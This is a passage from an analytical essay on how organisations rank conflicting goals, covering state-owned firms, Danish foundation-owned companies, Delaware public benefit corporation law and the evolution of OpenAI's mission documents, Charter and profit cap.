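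The company should then account for the cost of those goals separately, and the state should fund them openly. Suppose a railway loses $50m a year on a rural line that the government wants to keep. If the state pays the railway $50m for the line, it can judge managers on the profit from everything else. If the state pays nothing and the accounts combine the line with the rest of the business, managers can blame the line for losses they caused, and ministers can ask for more lines without funding them. Separate costing answers much of Jensen's complaint that a manager with two goals is accountable for neither. It works less well when the public goal affects every part of the business, as safety does.

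Under the guidelines, governments should also separate their role as owner from their role as regulator. A ministry that owns a telephone company and also sets the fees competitors pay to use the network has a reason to favour its own company. Boards should be able to set strategy and supervise management without ministers interfering in daily decisions. The state still sets the company's broad goals, but it should do so through published expectations and its votes as a shareholder rather than private calls to the chief executive.

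Norway has gone further by sorting its companies by goal. A 2022 government white paper uses two categories. In companies that mainly compete with others, the state seeks the highest possible return over time, within sustainable limits. This group includes Equinor, an oil and gas producer about two-thirds owned by the state. In the rest, the state seeks to achieve public-policy goals as efficiently as possible. This group includes Vinmonopolet, the retail monopoly for wine and spirits, where maximising sales would defeat the company's purpose. Norway also separates ownership from regulation. The trade ministry manages the state's Equinor shares, while the energy ministry handles petroleum licences.

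This is a limited-domain priority applied to whole companies. Some conflicts remain, since people can disagree about how much Equinor should spend on cutting emissions to stay within "sustainable limits". But managers know which goal comes first, and the state can pay separately for specific services, such as postal deliveries that would otherwise lose money.

Brazilian law gave Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, two goals without ranking them. Company law let the government steer it towards the public interest that had justified its creation, while the petroleum law of 1997 required it to compete under market conditions. Between 2011 and 2014 the government, worried about inflation, kept petrol and diesel prices below what Petrobras paid for imported fuel. The refining division lost more than 20 billion reais in 2012 alone, and private shareholders bore part of the cost of a policy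 that the government had not included in any budget. A huge corruption scandal damaged the company in the same years, so fuel prices explain only some of its decline.

Brazil's remedy closely resembled the OECD's advice. A 2016 law required state-controlled companies to publish their public-policy commitments and the costs of any obligations a private competitor would not accept. Petrobras then changed its bylaws to require the government to compensate it for such obligations. When truck drivers went on strike over diesel prices in 2018, the government paid for a temporary discount out of its own budget.

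### Companies that foundations own

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that controls an ordinary business, usually because the founder gave it the shares. Such foundations control some of Denmark's largest companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk, and the Carlsberg Foundation, which J.C. Jacobsen established in 1876, controls the brewer Carlsberg. Each holds less than a third of its company's capital but roughly three-quarters of the votes. The OpenAI Foundation likewise controls OpenAI without a majority stake.

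Under its charter, the first purpose of Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation is to provide a stable basis for its companies' commercial and research activities. Its second is to support scientific, humanitarian and social causes. The Carlsberg Foundation, also Danish, has mainly scientific purposes, starting with the Carlsberg Laboratory and research grants, but its charter also requires it to keep a majority of the votes in the brewery. In both cases the business and the philanthropy seldom compete, because dividends pay for the grants and the foundation can decide how much to give away after the company has earned the money.

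The economist Steen Thomsen and his co-authors have studied these companies for decades. In a frequently cited comparison from this research, foundation-owned Danish companies had about a 60% chance of surviving for 40 years, against about 10% for other companies. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues also found that foundation-owned companies borrow less and replace their top managers less often. Thomsen and Rose (2004) compared listed companies in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* and found that those with foundation owners performed no worse than the rest, which suggests that foundation-owned companies don't last longer simply because nobody can remove bad managers.

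These comparisons have a serious selection problem because founders tend to donate companies that have already succeeded. Statisticians can match companies by size, age and industry, but not easily by the quality of the business or the character of a founder who was willing to give it away. Measuring survival also favors foundation ownership because foundations rarely sell their companies. A company can disappear because a competitor bought it at a high price, which may have been a good outcome for its owners and customers. The research shows that a company can do well for a long time without profit-seeking owners in control, but not that a typical company would survive longer if a foundation took it over.

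Differences among the foundations may be more useful to a designer. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Hansmann and Thomsen studied just over a hundred foundation-owned companies and found that they performed better financially when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's. They suggest that a separate board behaves more like an outside owner and judges managers more objectively. This is a reason for caution about overlapping boards, although the study measured profits, not whether the foundation protected any wider purpose.

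The Novo Nordisk Foundation moved in the other direction in October 2025, when it demanded a much larger renewal of Novo Nordisk's board after the company had lost ground in the market for obesity drugs. The company's chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, became chair of the company's board as well. The foundation used its power over the company to improve the business, as the first purpose in its charter would suggest.

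### Which of these conditions do AI developers have?

No AI developer has a safety target comparable to 2% inflation. A statistical office publishes inflation every month, and the Bank of England does not choose how to calculate it. An AI developer can commit to limits on test results, but it usually writes both the tests and the limits. A developer could still copy part of the British system by letting an outside body set its limits and committing to send that body a public letter whenever it exceeded one.

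AI developers also lack a public owner that could cover the cost of unprofitable choices. In the invented example, choosing the safer option B over A cost $150m in profit. A state could reimburse a railway for lost profit like this, but a private developer's investors have to bear it. The developer could at least publish the amount, so outsiders could see what its commitment to safety had cost.

OpenAI's supervision is closer to the Danish model than that of most AI developers. A Danish authority oversees industrial foundations and must approve changes to their charters. State attorneys general have some comparable powers over American nonprofits, including the OpenAI Foundation, but a company without a controlling nonprofit has no such supervisor for its mission.

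OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue is growing very quickly, but they still depend on outside capital to build and run larger models. Carlsberg could pay for a laboratory out of beer sales, and brewing more beer did not make the laboratory's work more dangerous. An AI developer earns its money from the same product that creates most of the risk, so a foundation that waits for dividends before pursuing its mission may act too late to prevent harm.

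## What does public benefit corporation law require when goals conflict?

When an AI developer gives up profit for safety, its investors bear the cost. In an ordinary corporation, they might object that the directors had no right to spend their money that way. The public benefit corporation largely removes that objection, so Delaware's rules for such corporations are the starting point for determining what the directors of OpenAI Group and Anthropic owe and to whom.

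### The text of the statute

The rules are in sections 361 to 368 of the Delaware Code, under *Public Benefit Corporations*. Ordinary corporate law governs whatever those sections don't cover, including the stockholders' right to elect the board.

A PBC's certificate must identify the company as a PBC in its heading and name at least one specific public benefit. That benefit can be almost anything that helps, or reduces harm to, people or interests other than the stockholders as such. Section 365(a) requires the directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit.

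The section does not rank the interests it lists or assign them weights. Goals can conflict even within one group of interests, because the people an AI model affects include both users who want it soon and bystanders whom an accident would hurt. Stockholders' interests count only if they are financial, so an investor who would rather earn less than cause harm has to rely on the other two interests or on a vote.

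Under Section 365(b), a balancing decision satisfies directors' duties to the company and its stockholders if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The same subsection rules out any duty to the public. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) gives the example of a company whose certificate promises to support economic development in a particular city. The city cannot sue if the company provides no such support.

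Only stockholders can sue over how the company balances its goals, and under section 367 the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, a stake worth $2 million is enough when that is less than 2%. For a company worth $100 billion, the plaintiffs would need $2 billion of stock while it is private, but only $2 million once it is listed.

### A profitable release or a safer delay

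In the invented example used earlier, releasing a model to everyone earned $400m and carried a 1% chance of a serious accident, while delaying earned nothing and carried a 0.2% chance. Suppose the developer is a PBC whose stated benefit is safe AI, and that its directors read the test results, question the safety and sales staff, and discuss how each option would affect investors, the public and the stated benefit. Suppose also that none of them has a side deal that depends on the outcome.

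Either choice is then almost certainly lawful. The directors could release the model because the money would fund more research and 200m people would get a useful product. They could also delay the release to reduce the expected harm from an accident. If an accident would cost the public $50bn, the reduction is 0.8% of that, or $400m, which equals the profit given up by delaying. But the directors don't have to do this calculation, and a court would be unlikely to overrule them for estimating the cost of an accident at $10bn or $500bn instead.

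An ordinary corporation's board could probably also justify a delay by citing stockholders' long-run interests, and some of the scholars Dammann cites think even an empty claim to that effect would protect it. A PBC's directors can instead say openly that the delay will cost investors money they will never get back, and that they chose it to protect other people. That honesty is useful, particularly when a decision is expensive and a claimed benefit to stockholders would be hard to believe.

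The law offers much less help to someone who thinks the release is reckless. A stockholder with a large enough stake could sue, but would have to show that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or that no sensible person would have agreed with them. A decision to accept a 1% risk to earn $400m would probably pass the sensible-person test unless the evidence of danger was overwhelming. Under section 365(c), owning stock in the company does not by itself create a conflict, so directors whose shares would rise in value on the release can still count as disinterested.

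Even directors who breached the duty by ignoring the risk would probably pay no damages. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365(c), failing to balance competing interests does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for this purpose unless the directors have a conflict of interest or the certificate provides otherwise. Fisch and Solomon (2021), in *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation*, conclude that a successful suit over a company's social purpose could lead only to a court order, not to damages. Such an order might stop a future release but would be of little use after the release had happened.

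So the law permits directors to sacrifice profit and rarely compels them to.

### The first ruling, and what changes in a sale

The first court decision on the duties of PBC directors, *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, came on 29 July 2026, 13 years after Delaware introduced the form. According to the judge, Nathan Cook, in January 2025 MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was about to break a promise to its lenders to hold at least $17m in cash. Two investment funds that already owned about a quarter of its stock and held nearly $109m of its debt offered new money. In return, they could convert the debt into shares at $2.25 each, about a seventh of the price in the previous financing round, which would give them nearly 85% of the company.

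Three directors with no stake in the deal formed a committee, hired their own lawyers and bankers, and looked for a better alternative. Stockholders with more than half the shares objected and asked for a vote. The committee approved the deal without a vote, and some of the stockholders sued.

Under the *Revlon* rule, named after a 1986 case, directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available. They can't accept a lower bid because the bidder would treat workers or the public better. Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, since they cannot balance three interests while serving only one. Suppose two companies bid $120bn and $110bn for an AI developer, and the lower bidder promises to keep its safety staff and outside testing. A PBC's board could accept the lower bid. It could also accept the higher one, provided it had considered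 the other interests.

Cook left open how closely courts should examine such a choice. In a sale of control, judges normally ask whether the directors acted reasonably. This test is stricter than the usual one because even honest directors may be tempted to favour themselves in a sale. Cook thought a version of it might apply to PBCs, but did not have to decide, because the stockholders had failed to overcome the protection in section 365(b). They accepted that the committee was independent. They mainly complained that its bankers had not searched hard enough for a better offer, which concerned only the stockholders' financial interests. To show that the committee was uninformed, they would have had to address all three interests.

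They also failed the "sound judgment" test, which Cook read as a ban on waste. To commit waste, a company "would literally have to get nothing whatsoever for what it gave", and MPower had got the cash it needed. On that reading, a delay that preserved a valuable model or a release that brought in revenue would be very hard to challenge.

The stockholders argued that the committee had balanced nothing, but they first raised this in a brief, not in their complaint, and had never used their right to request the company's records. Cook dismissed the suit without finding out whether the committee had considered the students MPower was meant to help. The directors therefore received the protection for balancing decisions even though nobody had shown that they balanced anything. Better-prepared plaintiffs might succeed. Akerman, a law firm, responded by advising PBC boards to record in their minutes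 how they considered each interest. Those minutes would also give stockholders something to inspect, although a board can write careful minutes about a decision it had already made.

A PBC's board may refuse the highest bid, but stockholders can still sell their own shares. As Dammann points out, a hostile buyer who gained control could turn the company back into an ordinary corporation. The default PBC rules therefore do little to prevent the "amoral drift" that Hart and Zingales described.

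### How easily a company can leave

Delaware used to make it harder for a company to become a PBC or stop being one. At first, holders of 90% of the shares had to approve an ordinary corporation's conversion to a PBC, and from 2015 two-thirds had to. Converting back also required two-thirds. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 341*, which became law on 16 July 2020, removed these special voting requirements. A company can now convert in either direction by amending its certificate, which takes a board resolution and a majority of the outstanding voting shares. Stockholders elect the board, so the need for a resolution is unlikely to delay a determined majority for long.

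The same law removed a right that had made conversion expensive. Stockholders in some private companies who opposed becoming a PBC could previously ask a court to value their shares and have the company pay them that amount. Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020), a law firm's note to clients, correctly presents the changes as making it easier to become a PBC, but they also made it easier to stop being one.

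Two less noticeable amendments favoured directors. Before 2020, a disinterested director's failure to balance was protected from counting as bad faith or disloyalty only if the PBC wrote this protection into its certificate. The protection is now the default, and a company that wants a stricter rule must write one into its certificate. The legislature also reworded section 367 so that the minimum shareholding clearly applies to every kind of suit over the balance, not only to suits on the company's behalf. Section 363, which used to contain the special votes, now only prevents a nonprofit without stock from merging with a PBC.

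### Writing a stronger rule into the certificate

A company can undo much of this in its certificate of incorporation. Delaware lets the certificate define and limit the powers of directors and stockholders in almost any way that does not contradict state law, and require a larger vote for any corporate action. A PBC could require 80% of the shares to approve dropping its status. It could make a failure to balance competing interests count as disloyalty, which would expose directors to damages. It could also give a body with no financial interest a special class of stock with the right to veto amendments, so that the body could block a change that investors wanted.

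None of these clauses determines which goal takes priority. A certificate could do so with a rule like the one in the earlier example, which forbade the release of any model with more than a 0.5% chance of a serious accident. A stockholder could then ask a court to stop the release of the model with a 1% risk because it violated the certificate, without having to prove that the board had balanced competing interests badly. The 2% ownership minimum might not apply, since section 367 covers only suits to enforce the balancing duty. But the company would have to specify whose risk estimate counted.

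A clause telling directors to ignore investors altogether would be more legally doubtful, because the statute still requires directors to balance investors' financial interests, among other things. OpenAI Group's certificate contains such a clause for safety and security issues, and no court has tested it.

Few listed companies had used even the milder options when Dammann read the certificates of all 19 PBCs that had traded publicly by the end of 2023, leaving out one shell company with no business of its own:

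| Provision | Number of the 19 PBCs |
|---|---|
| Larger vote to drop PBC status | 4 |
| Share classes with unequal votes | 9 |
| At least one of these two | 11 |
| Easier stockholder suits over the public benefit | 0 |

Of the 15 companies that let a simple majority end their PBC status, 13 required a larger vote to change other parts of their certificates, so their lawyers evidently knew how to write such a clause. Dammann attributes some of the omissions to inexperience, because most of the law firms involved had taken only one PBC public, and the more experienced firms tended to include stronger protection. Unequal voting rights are a weak substitute for such a clause, since they protect the mission only while the founders who hold the extra votes believe in it.

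### Useful room or an empty label?

The first listed PBC was Laureate Education, a for-profit university operator that went public in February 2017. The insurer Lemonade followed in 2020. In early 2021, the cloud software company Veeva Systems became the first listed company to convert to a PBC. The National Law Review's *Public Benefit Corporations are Going Public* reported stockholder support of more than 99%, but that figure is less impressive because Veeva's founder and chief executive controlled the company through shares with extra votes. The glasses retailer Warby Parker became a PBC as it listed later that year, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *PBCs and the Pursuit of Corporate Good* (2022).

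Investors do not seem to value these companies less for being PBCs. Dammann had financial data for 17 of the 19 and compared each with 20 ordinary Delaware corporations of similar size and time on the market. The PBCs' average ratio of market value to the cost of their assets was 3.87, against 3.17 for the others, but the difference is too small to mean much with so few companies. The PBCs paid lower dividends and had about half as much debt relative to assets. They may have kept more money for their public goals, but these differences could also reflect their industries, which Dammann did not match. Their boards and their ratings for social and environmental conduct were similar to those of the other companies.

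Lawyers who advise companies tend to think the public benefit corporation form gives directors useful discretion. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026), Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues at the law firm Wilson Sonsini interpret the MPower ruling as confirming that an informed, disinterested board has "significant protection and flexibility". A founder who expects to refuse a profitable deal someday has good reason to want that protection before taking on investors.

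Fisch and Solomon are much more sceptical. They compared stockholders' rights in PBCs and ordinary corporations and found them almost identical. In both, only stockholders can elect and remove directors, vote on mergers and sue. Stockholders also set the share price, and the listed PBCs paid their managers much as other companies did. Etsy, an online marketplace, is an example of how stockholder pressure can affect a company. It held a private certification for responsible companies and intended to become a PBC, but after it missed its earnings targets, activist investors forced it to give up the certification and the planned conversion.

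Fisch and Solomon also read the stated purposes of 14 PBCs, including the four then publicly listed, and found most too vague to enforce or even to check. Lemonade's was to use technology and social impact to become "the world's most loved insurance company", but it didn't specify by whom. Anthropic's purpose clause is more serious, but a stockholder would have just as much trouble proving that a particular release violated it.

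These two views mostly concern different situations. Legal discretion helps directors who want to protect the mission but fear a lawsuit, though it doesn't make unwilling directors act or stop stockholders from replacing those who try. Dammann takes a middle position and advises legislators to wait, partly because 16 of the 19 companies had at least one sign of commitment, counting unequal share classes and private certification of past conduct. That count seems generous, since neither prevents a company from abandoning its commitment. An AI developer's public benefit status gives little assurance until one knows who chooses the directors and who can amend the certificate of incorporation.

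### xAI's short time as a benefit corporation

Elon Musk founded the AI developer xAI in 2023 and incorporated it in Nevada as a benefit corporation, the state's version of the public benefit corporation. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* quoted the company's purpose as having "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Nevada law required an outsider to assess the company's impact every year and required xAI to publish a report.

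In early 2024, Musk sued OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its founding mission. That May, his company xAI gave up its public benefit corporation status, according to state records that CNBC reported in 2025 and that MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* summarised. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the group that found the filings, accused xAI of using the status for publicity and then dropping it, according to a summary on Dailymotion of CNBC's story.

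The change was on the public record, but few people noticed. A year later, in May 2025, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen the form. Musk's lawyer made the same mistake that month in a court filing against OpenAI.

xAI never published an impact report. That was normal in Nevada, where one count cited by Fisch and Solomon found the required report on the website of just one benefit corporation out of 697. The company also held the status for less than a year and a half, so it may have owed only one or two reports. The records do not establish why it left, or whether it made any decision differently afterwards.

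A private Delaware PBC would need its stockholders' approval to give up its PBC status, but everyone else might learn of the change only when somebody asked the state for a copy of its new certificate of incorporation.

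## How has OpenAI ranked its goals in writing since 2015?

OpenAI began as a charity, so it had to file documents with regulators that other AI developers can keep private. Outsiders can use them to compare its stated goals almost from the beginning. The documents differ greatly in legal force, and much of the public argument about OpenAI's mission comes from treating a summary on a tax form as the legally binding purpose.

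### The purpose in the certificate

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, dated 8 December 2015, says the nonprofit's specific purpose is to fund the "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". It says the technology "will benefit the public" and that the nonprofit will seek to open source it "when applicable". The certificate rules out private gain. It also irrevocably dedicates the nonprofit's property to its purposes, so if the nonprofit closed, any remaining money would go to another charity or to a government. A copy is attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with the California attorney general.

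The certificate sets one goal, public benefit, and does not include private gain even as a secondary goal. It contains nothing about safety, or about what to do if publishing a system would help most people but let a few cause serious harm. The directors had to settle such questions themselves. Under the bylaws they were also the nonprofit's only members, so they elected their own successors and voted on any change to the certificate.

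In April 2020 OpenAI changed its purpose to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" and kept the ban on private gain. Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, quoted this wording in an open letter opposing the company's restructuring. The coalition argued that the purpose must take priority over any wish to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). That seems right, since the purpose describes an outcome and does not require OpenAI itself to bring it about.

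### The Charter and the promise to step aside

OpenAI had already stated the same mission in its 2018 Charter, where it defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI added that it would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve it.

The clearest ranking in the Charter is the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." The word "primary" puts humanity ahead of investors and staff. Because the Charter was a public statement, this duty was at first only a moral commitment. The sentence also doesn't rank humanity's interests against each other. The Charter calls for safe AGI, widely shared benefits and a place for OpenAI at "the cutting edge of AI capabilities", but a company trying to stay in front has less time to spend on safety.

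To address that conflict, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with the project and start assisting it. OpenAI wrote that it was worried about a late race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

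OpenAI's promise to stop competing and help a rival applies only if the rival is careful and likely enough to succeed. It would apply if OpenAI thought a careful rival had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, but at 40% OpenAI could keep competing. If the rival is careless, OpenAI may keep racing whatever the odds, perhaps with good reason, because stepping aside would leave that rival in front.

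The promise is less precise than the number suggests. OpenAI would have to estimate a competitor's progress, much of which is secret, and judge whether the competitor shared its values. The Charter names nobody else to do this, so in practice the company would decide whether its own promise applied. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Time in August 2026 that he expected to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). If he is right, a developer a year behind would probably be inside the two-year window. But OpenAI could reply that the promise covers only projects that get close to AGI before it does.

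### The 2019 operating agreement

The Charter gained legal force in March 2019. OpenAI had decided it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff, so it announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit's board (OpenAI, 2019). The company's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the aims of the Charter. Every investor and employee had to sign an agreement that this obligation came first, even if it cost them their whole financial stake.

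The agreement of Aestas (2023), a company through which OpenAI staff held stakes, opens with a notice that the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The company might never make a profit and could put all its cash back into research. OpenAI Global, a later company in the group, advised investors to think of their money as something like a donation.

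On paper, this clause gives the mission strict priority, which would have left profit almost no influence on OpenAI's decisions. In practice, its effect was probably to leave investors without grounds to complain. It let the company give up profit, but the duty to pursue the mission came from the nonprofit's directors, who controlled the company.

OpenAI also restricted who could apply the ranking. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the company at one time, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts to investors and employees. OpenAI repeated that it would merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race, even if investors got nothing.

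In a follow-up letter in May 2025, Not For Private Gain (2025) found that this contractual priority would not carry over automatically if OpenAI's for-profit became a public benefit corporation under Delaware's default rules. OpenAI would have to write the priority into the new company's documents. In October, OpenAI did so for safety and security decisions only.

### How the profit cap worked

The operating agreement also capped investors' returns, with a limit of 100 times the amount invested for the first round. Any returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

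| Investor's share of profits before the cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $600m | $600m | $0 |
| $1.5bn | $1bn | $500m |
| $40bn | $1bn | $39bn |

OpenAI expected that AGI might produce far more money than it owed investors, and wanted most of that value to benefit everyone. The cap on investors' returns was also meant as a safety measure. According to *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI might otherwise try to "capture value without bound" and deploy something catastrophically dangerous.

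A cap could give the same investor a reason to prefer a cautious plan to a reckless one. Suppose the cautious plan would certainly bring the investor's share to $1.2bn, while the reckless plan has an equal chance of bringing it to $3bn or nothing. Without the cap, the reckless plan is worth $1.5bn on average, so an investor who cares only about average profit prefers it. With the cap, it is worth $500m on average, while the cautious plan pays $1bn.

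However, the nonprofit now has a financial reason to prefer the reckless plan, which would bring it an average of $1bn, compared with $200m from the cautious one. The arrangement makes sense only if the nonprofit's directors take their duty to humanity seriously and weigh the harm as well as the money. The cap also has no effect at lower levels of profit, where an investor whose share could rise from $100m to $600m has as much reason to want the extra money as any other shareholder.

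Even a hundredfold cap on investors' returns can matter if a company grows enough. Speakers on Chicago Booth's podcast *Profit or Purpose?* described that limit as "almost infinite return", which was a reasonable view in 2019. Ignoring dilution, an investor who bought in at a valuation of $3bn would make 100 times the original stake if the company's value rose to $300bn. OpenAI raised money in March 2026 at a valuation of $852bn, after the restructuring had removed the cap.

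OpenAI negotiated lower caps individually with later investors. Altman described the cap as "single digits now" in 2021, according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post that collected the public evidence. The post also cites 2023 press reports that caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would pass 200 times after four increases and 600 times after ten, so it would only weakly restrain investors who can wait.

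### The mission on the tax forms

The annual tax form for American charities asks for a brief description of their mission or most significant activities. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared OpenAI's answers for every year from 2016 to 2024:

| Tax year | Wording or change |
|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | To advance digital intelligence for the benefit of "humanity as a whole", while "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; to help the world build safe AI, spread its benefits widely and evenly, and share plans openly |
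| 2018 and 2019 | Drops the sentence about openly sharing plans and capabilities |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | The mission becomes building "general-purpose artificial intelligence"; OpenAI will itself "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022 and 2023 | Adds "safely", so that the AI "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

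The 2024 form, which became public in November 2025, dropped "safely", the reference to safe AI technology, the promise to distribute benefits widely and evenly, and "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI had used that last phrase when it announced its founding in 2015. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reported that OpenAI used it again in its 2016 application for tax exemption. OpenAI had been raising money from profit-seeking investors for years before it dropped the phrase.

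Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, pointed out in Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (February 2026) that OpenAI had dropped "safely" from its mission statement. Ebrahim thinks the changes signal that OpenAI now puts profit above the safety of its products. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that every earlier version had included "safely", but the article's list shows the word only in the 2022 and 2023 versions. The list also contains six versions, which means five changes rather than the six in the title. Still, every version before 2024 mentioned safe AI in some way, so Ebrahim was right that something substantial had gone.

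The deleted wording came from a summary on OpenAI's tax form. As Willison points out, the tax authority can use the form to judge whether a charity still deserves its exemption, so the wording has some legal significance. But editing the form doesn't amend the certificate, and the directors' duty is to the purpose stated there. Since 2020, that purpose had been to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the 2024 form repeats it almost word for word. OpenAI also said that it had rephrased the mission to serve the same goal. The deletion is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI changed its priorities in 2025.

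Critics have made this mistake with other forms too. In a letter to the California attorney general, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wrote that OpenAI's "express purpose" was to advance digital intelligence without a need for financial return. That wording comes from the description of activities on the 2017 registration form. The certificate attached to the form gives a different purpose and doesn't contain the wording. More recently, *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the restructuring, stated that OpenAI had removed safety from its nonprofit's mission.

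Ebrahim's stronger argument is that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if their mission doesn't mention it. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, would presumably disagree, since she welcomed OpenAI's commitment to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security" (Delaware News, 2025). OpenAI Group's certificate does require directors to consider only the mission when they make safety and security decisions. But a director who believed that releasing a risky model quickly would benefit humanity most could vote for release and still follow that rule. If the mission explicitly mentioned safety, that vote would be harder to defend.

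### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026, OpenAI published *Our principles*, a statement by its chief executive that lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability (Altman, 2026). Democratization means resisting the concentration of power. Empowerment means giving people useful AI and wide freedom to use it. Universal prosperity depends on cheap and plentiful computing. Resilience depends on working with governments and other companies against new risks. Adaptability means changing position as OpenAI learns more.

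Altman numbered the principles but did not rank them. Under adaptability, he warned that OpenAI might at times have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". In the invented release decision, option A would serve empowerment by reaching 200m people, while a delay would serve resilience. Under Altman's warning, OpenAI might choose the delay, but he did not specify how much danger would justify it or who would decide. The principles also don't mention investors' returns, so they don't settle the conflict that the 2019 agreement addressed most directly.

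The differences from the Charter are easiest to see clause by clause:

| Subject | Charter, 2018 | *Our principles*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom OpenAI serves | A "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity; a promise to minimise conflicts of interest | The same mission, without a stated duty or any mention of conflicts of interest |
| Power | Avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power" | Resist concentration of power; make key decisions through democratic processes |
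| Benefits | Use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all | Give everyone access; build infrastructure to lower costs; governments may need new economic models |
| Safety | Do the research needed to make AGI safe and encourage others to adopt it | Make safe systems, continue alignment research and help society defend itself |
| Competition | Stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI, and assist it | Expect periods when OpenAI must work with others to solve serious problems "before proceeding further" |
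| Technical leadership | OpenAI must be at the cutting edge | No equivalent statement |
| Changes to the text | No provision | Explain when, how and why the principles change |

*Our principles* has some advantages for someone worried about safety. It calls for caution under uncertainty and for relaxing constraints only as evidence accumulates. It also covers social harms and defences against engineered diseases, which the Charter doesn't mention. But it discusses AGI less, using the abbreviation twice, compared with 12 times in the much shorter Charter. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* similarly found that the emphasis had moved from safety and long-term risk towards prosperity and infrastructure.

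### Did the principles replace the Charter?

Altman did not mention or repeal the Charter in *Our principles*, but some readers concluded that OpenAI had withdrawn its promise to step aside. Euronews (2026) contrasted the new text with the Charter and reported that the company would "no longer" step aside.

OpenAI must also keep the Charter public. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed when it restructured, states that OpenAI Group "will publish" the Charter and describes it as containing the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. A month later, Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) took this to mean that the promise to step aside had survived with the rest of the text. The coalition checked again in September 2026 and found the Charter, including the promise, still on OpenAI's website.

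The principles did not replace the Charter, but the Charter's status is weaker than it was in 2019. Investors then had to accept that the obligation to the Charter came before their financial interests, whereas the memorandum explicitly requires only that OpenAI Group publish it. Not For Private Gain described this as a duty to "adopt" the Charter, which is a stronger verb than the memorandum uses. The coalition's reading has some support because the Charter is described as the principles the company "will use", though a lawyer for OpenAI could argue that this wording is only background.

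The newer principles seem to guide more of what OpenAI publishes about itself. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* said "five core principles" guide the company's work. The same month, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, named three main goals in *Built for broad benefit* (2026): an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth with widely shared gains, and a personal AGI for everyone. They did not rank these goals either, although they called building AI "in service of humanity" their first commitment.

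They also supported an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown in frontier development when necessary. A coordinated slowdown would address a race among many developers, which the Charter's promise to assist one careful project would not. But it would require other companies and governments to agree, while OpenAI could keep its Charter promise alone.

### Flexibility or fewer commitments?

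The best argument for flexible wording is that OpenAI developed so differently from its earlier plans. In 2019 it had about 100 employees and intended to focus "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". It hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe AGI. Instead it became one of the world's largest consumer software companies. Altman cites GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose weights OpenAI hesitated to release out of a fear he now considers misplaced. A detailed rule from that period might have delayed useful products or missed dangers that nobody had foreseen.

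The promise to step aside is dated in a similar way. It seems to have been written for a situation in which one careful project approaches AGI ahead of the others. If several developers are close together, it is unclear which of them OpenAI should assist, or whether helping one would slow the race at all.

The argument against flexible principles is that a company benefits most from them when keeping a promise would be expensive. The Charter identifies a situation in which OpenAI must give up its commercial ambitions. *Our principles* predicts that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate before going further, but it doesn't specify what would trigger this and requires no particular sacrifice. Altman promised to be transparent about changes to the company's operating principles, yet he introduced the new ones without explaining what they meant for the existing ones.

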